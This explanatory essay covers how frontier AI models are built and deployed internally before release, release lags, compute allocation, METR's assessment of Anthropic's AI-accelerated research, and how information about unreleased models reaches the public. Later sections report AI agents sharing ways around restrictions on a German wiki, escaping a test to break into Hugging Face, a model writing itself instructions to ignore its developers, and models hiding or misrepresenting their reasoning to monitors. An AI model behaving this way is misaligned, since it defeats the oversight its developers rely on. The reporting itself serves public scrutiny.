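# Public awareness and news coverage of frontier AI development

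## How frontier AI is made, and which parts the public meets

A frontier model is an AI model whose general ability is at or near the highest of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models and are known in the field as AI laboratories. Most people meet the laboratories' work through a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, in which the user types a request and a model writes the answer. The chatbot comes at the end of a long process, most of which happens inside the company and in data centres it owns or rents. Outsiders learn about the earlier stages only from what the company publishes and what journalists find out. Critics of AI journalism often complain that coverage of chatbots displaces coverage of the rest of the process.

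### From experiment to chatbot

A chatbot and a model are different things. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A laboratory can also run a model that isn't part of any public product.

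Work on a new model starts with experiments. Researchers train models of various sizes to learn which ideas deserve a full-scale attempt, and they train some models that never leave the company. This exploration costs more than the final training run of a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it estimates that final runs took 12.3% and 22.6% of this spending. Three companies are a small sample, but the usual figure for what a model cost to train clearly leaves out most of the work. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage. The Chinese estimates were possible because both companies went public in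 Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending in the process.

The full-scale run begins with pre-training. Staff gather and clean an enormous collection of text, images and other material, and the model works through it. With text, the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights after errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A passer-by may see the building but will not know about the run unless the company mentions it. According to a stock-market filing of May 2026 quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, was then training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre.

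Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training corrects this. Developers show the base model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

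Some of the tests check for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A laboratory may bring in an independent evaluator, such as METR, to do part of the testing or review the laboratory's evidence. The public learns the results from the system card, a document in which the laboratory reports a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually at release. The public can therefore see part of the testing, but late and mostly through the company's own account.

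Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, before release and sometimes instead of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by access, as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment differs from testing in that its purpose is to get work done, such as writing code or helping to build the next model, rather than to learn about the model itself. In practice the two overlap, and published dates seldom distinguish between them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a model may also remain internal and never be released.

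The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a lag of roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, a period that covered both use and safety testing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The lag for GPT-5 is uncertain. Delaney and colleagues cite three weeks, but that is how long METR had access to the model, and OpenAI may have worked with it for longer.

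The model that employees use can also differ from the one that customers later get. Delaney and colleagues note that insiders may work with variants that lack the usual safety filters, and that internal models often have access to the company's own code and training systems. Outsiders see none of this while it happens. The February date for Mythos Preview became public through the model's system card. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, conclude that external oversight of such use is limited. They propose that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards are in place, and what rules govern decisions about the models.

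Turning an internal model into a public product takes further work, which the podcaster and essayist Patel (2026) describes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. Staff must build classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests, and design the screens customers will use. They must arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with lawyers and publicity. They must also train the model in skills that the laboratory's own research does not need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from research, so a laboratory that gains more from using a model than from selling it has a reason to postpone or skip the release.

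In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public deployment. One participant described a middle course in which the company keeps the large model internal and sells cheaper models trained on the large model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Chatbot users would then be talking to a weaker model, without access to the large one.

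Once a chatbot is on sale, anyone with an account can try it, journalists can report what it does, and researchers can test it for faults without first asking the company's permission.

### Compute and data centres

Every stage from the first experiment to the chatbot's answers runs on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity supply, cooling and network connections that the chips need. Companies often measure a fleet of chips by the power it draws. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Compute was Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion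 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which cites the company's share prospectus.

The same hardware can train models, run research and serve users, so people who live beside a data centre cannot tell from the street which of these it is doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users, after research and development took the larger share the year before. While training Grok 5 at Colossus II, SpaceX also agreed to rent capacity there and at its sister site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Chips are not perfectly interchangeable, and Anthropic has spent years on software that decides which work to run on which supplier's chips. But they are interchangeable enough that Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,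 propose slowing AI progress by moving compute from research to customers. Their plan also requires companies to disclose how they use their compute and an independent auditor to verify the figures.

### From ChatGPT's launch to December 2026

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023. If OpenAI had been using GPT-4 for about six months before its release, the company already had a stronger model than the one it offered the public when ChatGPT launched.

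ChatGPT gained a million sign-ups in five days and passed 100 million weekly users within a year, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. It passed 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Growth then slowed, and OpenAI missed an internal target of a billion by the end of 2025. The company announced on 31 July 2026 that it had reached a billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI.

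The public learned more gradually about unreleased models, which laboratories have built but the public cannot use. In July 2025 an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, at gold-medal level. In April 2026 Anthropic publicly described Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale. By the autumn the leading laboratories had stronger models than the ones they sold. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that staff at both companies feared some models were too dangerous ever to release. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

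Two essays objected to laboratories keeping such models internal. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argued on the day of the Axios story that the release lag harms transparency, and that laboratories should do their research only with models they have already released. Patel similarly proposed on 2 December that no model should help build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Without such a rule, Patel expects the lag to grow, because laboratories lose more by stopping to prepare a release when progress is faster. This forecast is based on incentives, but laboratories also have an incentive to release models sooner, since they still need customers' money to pay for compute.

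### How news coverage shapes what people think about

Agenda setting, an idea from the study of journalism, helps in judging whether coverage of frontier AI is adequate. It is the influence of news coverage on which subjects people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in a 1972 study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were, and the answers closely matched the emphasis that news outlets had given to each issue. This match didn't show whether the coverage had influenced the voters, because editors also follow their readers' concerns. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later tested the direction of influence by showing volunteers edited television newscasts over several days. The volunteers came to rate problems as more important when the editing had made them more prominent.

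Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject a news story stresses. A reporter can present the same data centre as a burden on the local electricity grid or as the place where a company trains its next model. Someone counting articles would record both as coverage of data centres, but a reader could finish the electricity story without learning anything about frontier AI.

Awareness is having heard of something, and knowledge is being able to say correctly what it is or does. Someone may recognise the name ChatGPT, and use the product every day, without knowing that it runs on a separate model or that its maker has a stronger one. A survey that asks only whether people have heard of AI will not detect this lack of knowledge.

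### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint about chatbots and the news contains four claims. They require different kinds of evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

1. **Coverage of AI centres on chatbots.** Researchers can test this by sorting a large sample of stories by subject. The result will depend on the sorting rules, since a story about OpenAI's finances may name ChatGPT in every paragraph and still not be about a chatbot.

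2. **Research and data-centre construction get little attention.** This does not follow from a focus on chatbots, because the total amount of AI news can grow and leave room for everything. Research and construction also need separate counts. A building site has neighbours, planning hearings and electricity bills, all of which a local reporter can find, while an experiment inside a laboratory has no such witnesses.

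3. **The public therefore misjudges what exists.** Surveys can show whether people hold wrong beliefs about AI. Showing that coverage caused those beliefs is harder. People may be mistaken because the laboratories kept something secret, or because they never read the stories that journalists did write.

4. **Oversight suffers as a result.** This holds only so far as legislators and regulators depend on public attention to learn about a problem or to act on it. Officials may have their own sources, including confidential reports from the companies, and they can also overlook things without any help from the press. When Stix and colleagues warned in 2025 of a "serious blind spot" about internal deployment, they traced it to policymakers' own concentration on models that companies release.

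## What AI laboratories build and use before the public sees it

The release lag is how long the public waits for a model, while the capability gap is the difference in ability between the best unreleased model and the best public one. A laboratory that tests a model for six months while the rest of the field makes little progress withholds little extra ability. When progress is fast, a lag of even a few weeks may mean a real difference in ability. The lag cannot be calculated for a model that is never released, however far ahead it is.

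### Dated cases

For most models, outsiders know little beyond the release date, but they can estimate when training ended for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged that the final training run probably lasted from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in late February 2025, about five months later. Post-training and testing took up part of that time, so staff probably had the finished model for less than five months.

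OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model of July 2025 is a clearer case of a gap between what a laboratory has and what it releases. When GPT-5 went on sale in early August, many customers must have taken it for OpenAI's best model, but the company was holding back the olympiad model, which had reached gold-medal standard, for months more. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 28 August 2025, Acharya and Delaney treated this as an instance of a general pattern. Policymakers were debating chatbots and deepfakes at the time, but Acharya and Delaney argued that internal models are the first to develop dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping to design biological weapons. The same models increasingly do the research that produces their successors, so a security failure in one generation could carry over into the next.

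Acharya and Delaney wanted both more outside scrutiny of these models and better protection against rivals and spies. These aims conflict, because some of the details that would let an outsider judge a model would also help a competitor copy it. Their main example was also weaker than their argument, because a model that excels at olympiad problems shows a gap in mathematics, and nobody could infer from that how far ahead OpenAI was in any dangerous capability.

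Anthropic's Mythos Preview came closer to what they had in mind because it was especially good at finding security flaws. Employees had access to it for 42 days before Anthropic announced it in April 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives the period as "at least six weeks." Anthropic made the test results public but gave only selected partners access to the model, so the announcement reduced the secrecy without closing the capability gap. Journalists can shorten the delay before the public hears of a model, but not the delay before the public can use it.

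In the autumn of 2026, mathematical results became the most visible sign of what the laboratories had built. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library confirmed the proof the next day, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

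The proof leaves no doubt about the ability, but it is less useful as evidence of a gap. Claude is Anthropic's name for its whole family of models, so readers cannot tell from a credit to "Claude" whether Alpöge used a model that paying customers also had. To work out any gap, an outsider would need to know the version, when staff first had it, and how much compute Alpöge used.

OpenAI's topology papers of 4 December 2026 are easier to classify, because an internal model produced the results. GeekRadar described them that month in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The papers disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result comes with a Lean proof that any mathematician can check, though only OpenAI decides who can use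 the model.

These cases are not a representative sample. A company has good reason to announce a medal or a famous proof, and much less reason to announce a model that is only somewhat better than the one it sells. Leaks and staff warnings reveal a few more models. The cases show that laboratories sometimes have models well ahead of their products, but not how often this happens or how large the gap usually is.

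### From months to ability

If a measurable ability doubles every D months and the public gets each model L months after the staff do, the ability doubles L/D times during the delay. The laboratory's internal model is therefore ahead of the public one by a factor of 2^(L/D).

METR often measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes about half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. The table applies the formula to a public model with a time horizon of eight hours. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

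| Release lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Internal model's lead, 2^(L/D) | Internal model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 1.4 times | about 11 hours |
| 2 months | 2 months | 2 times | 16 hours |
| 6 months | 2 months | 8 times | 64 hours |

Halving the doubling time squares the lead. With a two-month lag, the lead would grow modestly, from a factor of 1.4 to 2, but with a six-month lag it would grow from 2.8 to 8. A laboratory whose research speeds up can therefore move further ahead of what the public can use, even if it releases its models as promptly as before.

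The formula assumes steady exponential growth and a constant lag, but models arrive in jumps. The gap may nearly vanish on the day of a release and open again when staff receive the next model. The formula also assumes that the public eventually gets the same model, although customers may get a smaller or more restricted one. It uses a single number for ability, although a laboratory might be far ahead in mathematics and hardly ahead in writing letters. Also, a model that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as useful.

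### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed public evidence on whether progress inside the laboratories has sped up.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data.

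METR could see the scores of unreleased models, but it neither asked for nor received permission to try those models itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic could also turn down individual requests. But METR did learn when models became available to most employees, which outsiders almost never know. Those dates let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold.

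METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It added that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

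Reasonable alternative analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. To explain that drop, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. The best models also get nearly everything right on many of the tests, so the scores no longer separate them well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts these limits and still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, since nearly all the alternative analyses show some acceleration, and the serious uncertainty is about its size.

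The index does not measure doublings, so the 1.9 figure cannot go directly into the formula above. But if each extra point on the index corresponds to a fixed percentage gain in the time horizon, progress at 1.9 times the old speed would cut a doubling time of four months to about two months.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. However, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

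Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. A model's ability comes from training compute and from better methods. Compute has not sped up, so better methods must supply all the extra progress. If each had supplied half of past progress, methods would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

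2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the amount of compute for experiments stays on its old course, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement in methods. That means four to nine times as much effective labour.

3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

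Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Such reports are weak evidence, because experienced programmers in a 2025 METR experiment believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The three steps also rest on simple assumptions that could be well off. Still, the direction of the argument is sound, because a twofold speed-up in results requires a considerably larger speed-up in people's work.

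All of this would have been hard to see from the public releases alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models on their own fit a different pattern, in which ability jumped once with Mythos and otherwise grew at the old pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) That reading is hard to maintain when the internal models are included. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. That difference is well within METR's margin of error, so the shape of the curve supports Mowshowitz's point better than the change in the estimate does.

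AP (2026) reported the finding on the day it was published. In the story's summary line, AP wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, although it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range of 1.3 to 3.

### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra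 notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are also missing.

The public therefore has METR's conclusion and part of the evidence, mainly the index, and must trust METR for the rest. Some grounds for that trust are public. METR decided its own methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

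Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before the assessment, defends the arrangement. It argues that a laboratory cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as facts about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with access like an employee's can instead see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. This is a reasonable way to handle the conflict between scrutiny and secrecy, and the public learned more than it would have without METR. But the company under review decided which evidence stayed secret, and its reason, the risk of speeding up competitors, could cover almost any informative fact about its research.

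The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give a rare view of what such editing can change. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

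The numbers hardly differ, but Anthropic's safety policy set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Readers of the August report could tell that the company was below the threshold, but not how close the private estimate was to it.

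### How laboratories divide their compute

Another way to estimate how much AI development happens out of public view is to compare the computing used for research with the computing used to serve customers. The best breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports based on documents for investors put its computing spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models to answer requests) and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which raises the research spending for 2024 to $2 billion. Adding training brings research and development to $5 billion, or about 74% of the total, and inference makes up the other 26%.

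These figures are approximate because the documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last months of the year. They also presumably leave out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the public's share of all the computing done with those models was somewhat higher.

OpenAI's research compute almost certainly grew in 2025, even though research fell from 74% of the company's compute to about 50%, because the total grew so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of 386,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later. Applying the research shares to those totals gives roughly 285,000 chips in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, about three times as many. The calculation is crude because it combines full-year shares with year-end totals, but the true figures would have to be very different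 for research compute to have fallen.

Part of this compute trained models that OpenAI later sold. Epoch AI allows for the delay by comparing each period's spending with the models that companies released one quarter later. The published categories do not show where OpenAI counts the compute that its own staff use when they work with an unreleased model. In 2025, about half of the compute did not go directly to customers, but that share does not measure how much better the internal models were.

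Laboratories can also have an advantage when the public uses the same model, because they can run it with more compute. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who suggests that companies run their AIs with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The difference is real, though that figure is a loose guess. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science. Very few customers could afford to repeat that, even with full access to the model.

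METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Reasons to think the gap is small

A laboratory that keeps its best model to itself gives up the income from selling it, and a rival may sell something equally good in the meantime. Looking back on 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models held only a small lead over freely downloadable ones that run on a personal computer. It expected new abilities to become widely available in less than a year. A company with such a small lead has to keep improving what it sells. OpenAI gave its users a growing share of its compute in 2025, which fits this account, since a company turning away from the public would be unlikely to do that.

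Stix and colleagues predicted the opposite in April 2025. They expected the most advanced models to take over part of the AI researchers' work, the scarcest and most valuable labour in the company. The leading company could then extend its lead and would have less and less reason to release anything. Both accounts could be right at different times. While several laboratories are at a similar level, each needs customers and publicity. If one gains a clear lead because its models speed up its research, the pressure to release weakens just when its internal model is most valuable.

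Epoch AI's comparison shows only how quickly downloadable models catch up with the models on sale. If the laboratories are keeping stronger ones back, downloadable models are further behind the true frontier than the comparison suggests.

People inside the laboratories have sometimes played down the gap between their internal models and public ones. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in its laboratories were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering and did much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming. Murati's remark may have been a fair description of the models that were finished at the time, but it was a poor guide to what customers would soon see. It is unsafe to rely on now because it is more than two years old and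 laboratories withheld models in 2026.

Working inside a laboratory may also give people less extra knowledge than outsiders suppose. Employees know about their own company's models but not its rivals', and companies restrict some information even among their own staff. Many methods become public through papers, downloadable models that use similar techniques, or conversations between researchers. Much of what stays secret, such as the exact mixture of training data, matters to competitors but would not change anyone's view of the risks.

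The reaction to METR's assessment offers a partial test of this. Mowshowitz was not surprised by it, and points out that a system card six weeks earlier had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Company leaders had also warned publicly that progress was accelerating. A careful reader of published documents could thus have come fairly close to METR's figure without inside access, but the evidence was too thin to rule out lower estimates. Some experts who follow these documents closely expected less. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

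Employees can also give an unreleased model a task, see whether it succeeds, and change the experiment the same afternoon. Documents cannot replace this advantage, and even METR, with eleven weeks of access, worked from records and interviews. If research continues to speed up, an outsider who is two months behind will miss more than one who was two months behind in 2024.

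## How information about unreleased systems gets out, and how it can be checked

People outside an AI company learn about its unreleased models from the company's publications, evaluators it gives access to, securities filings and court records, staff who talk to reporters, and incidents that outsiders notice. The company controls its own publications and has considerable say over what evaluators may repeat. It has very little control over what outsiders find on public websites, though they see only a small part of what happened.

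### Company posts and system cards

A laboratory decides what to publish about an unreleased model and when. VandeHei and Allen note in *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026) that US regulation is light enough that companies can choose when to report worrying behaviour. A system card usually comes out with the model it describes, so a model that is never released may never have one.

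System cards also tend to describe how a model is inclined to behave without listing the times it behaved that way. In early September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight. It had kept quiet about an incident in May, when its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) used a German website to share ways around the company's restrictions. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific incidents.

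OpenAI explained that it had classified the episode as research. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company had mostly treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, as a scientific question to cover in publications such as system cards. It handled security breaches through a separate process. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI says it disclosed that breach publicly the next day. The public could therefore hear about an incident almost at once or months later, depending on how staff had classified it.

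On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure for reporting misalignment, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to a track. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, mostly complex cases that involve other organisations, will take longer, but Fried and Sabin give no deadline for them. Security and legal obligations can delay the details further. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, so the company still makes the final decision.

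Under these rules, the public may wait longest to learn about the incidents that most affected outsiders. Some of that delay is justified, because publishing a flaw before the system's owner has fixed it helps attackers.

OpenAI published six cases along with the procedure. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. Both can be right if staff discovered some of the behaviour long after it happened.

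### Evaluators whom the companies let in

An independent evaluator can see things that a company would never publish, but only on terms the company accepts. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and was unusually open about those terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast AI was progressing there. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

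The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for review and approval. METR sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information the companies supplied.

The companies still had considerable power over what reached the public. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason, without an announcement. The public report therefore covers the companies that chose to stay. If one had left because it found the process too uncomfortable, readers would not have known that it had taken part.

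A company could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing important to those conclusions was missing, but it acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting details without notice. Where there is no notice, readers can therefore conclude only that METR thought any omission was unimportant to its conclusions.

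Because METR needed good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, which is ordinary editorial caution. The public loses more from the lack of comparisons, because someone deciding which company needs closer supervision would want them.

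The pilot's main advantage was its timing. METR assessed companies rather than individual models and designed the exercise to recur at intervals whether or not a product release was near, which is impossible for a system card tied to a release. METR also tried the internal models itself, which it did not do in its autumn assessment of Anthropic.

Some evaluators test a company's defences by attacking them. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is a better check than reading the company's description of the system, because even an honest description can miss vulnerabilities.

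Access can also give investigators more evidence than people can read. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR published its findings in late August. METR had the records but admitted, in a passage VandeHei and Allen quote, that it had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

### Securities filings and court cases

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus, which its executives and lawyers write. Investors can sue if the prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important. In the United States, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission comment on drafts but do not test AI models. When the prospectus comes out depends on when the company wants to raise money, which may have nothing to do with when a model becomes dangerous or useful.

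AI laboratories have disclosed facts in prospectuses that they had not volunteered elsewhere, including the research spending of Z.ai and MiniMax. Anthropic stated in an amended filing in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Companies can black out parts of the contracts they file when the details are not material to investors and they normally keep them private. They also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because a warning in the prospectus helps to defend them if the danger comes about. A frightening risk warning is therefore poor evidence that executives expect the event.

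Lawsuits can reveal documents that companies would not have chosen to publish. Each side must hand over relevant records that the other requests, and a judge decides which of them stay sealed, as trade secrets usually do. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails that the company's founders had sent each other years earlier. Readers can compare such records with what the same people were telling the public at the time, but the records usually come out too late to help anyone judge a current model.

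### Staff who speak

Employees can tell reporters about a model while the company is still using it. Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They also described advanced models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether the control problem was fixable, and were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal and whether to train new ones at all.

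An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither reply gave outsiders a way to measure how far ahead the unreleased models were.

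Alpöge had credited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Claude without saying which version, and Mills reported that it was an unreleased "research" version. If Mills is right, the proof is evidence of a capability gap in mathematics.

With so many sources, the story is unlikely to rest on one person's grudge or misunderstanding. But they do not amount to two dozen independent observations, because colleagues attend the same meetings and repeat the same rumours, and a few people who had worked directly with the models may have informed many of the others. Readers cannot tell who saw what, though Mills presumably can.

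Staff also take a risk when they pass information out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) describes an example at OpenAI. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal broke the news that the company had fired three members of its safety staff, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

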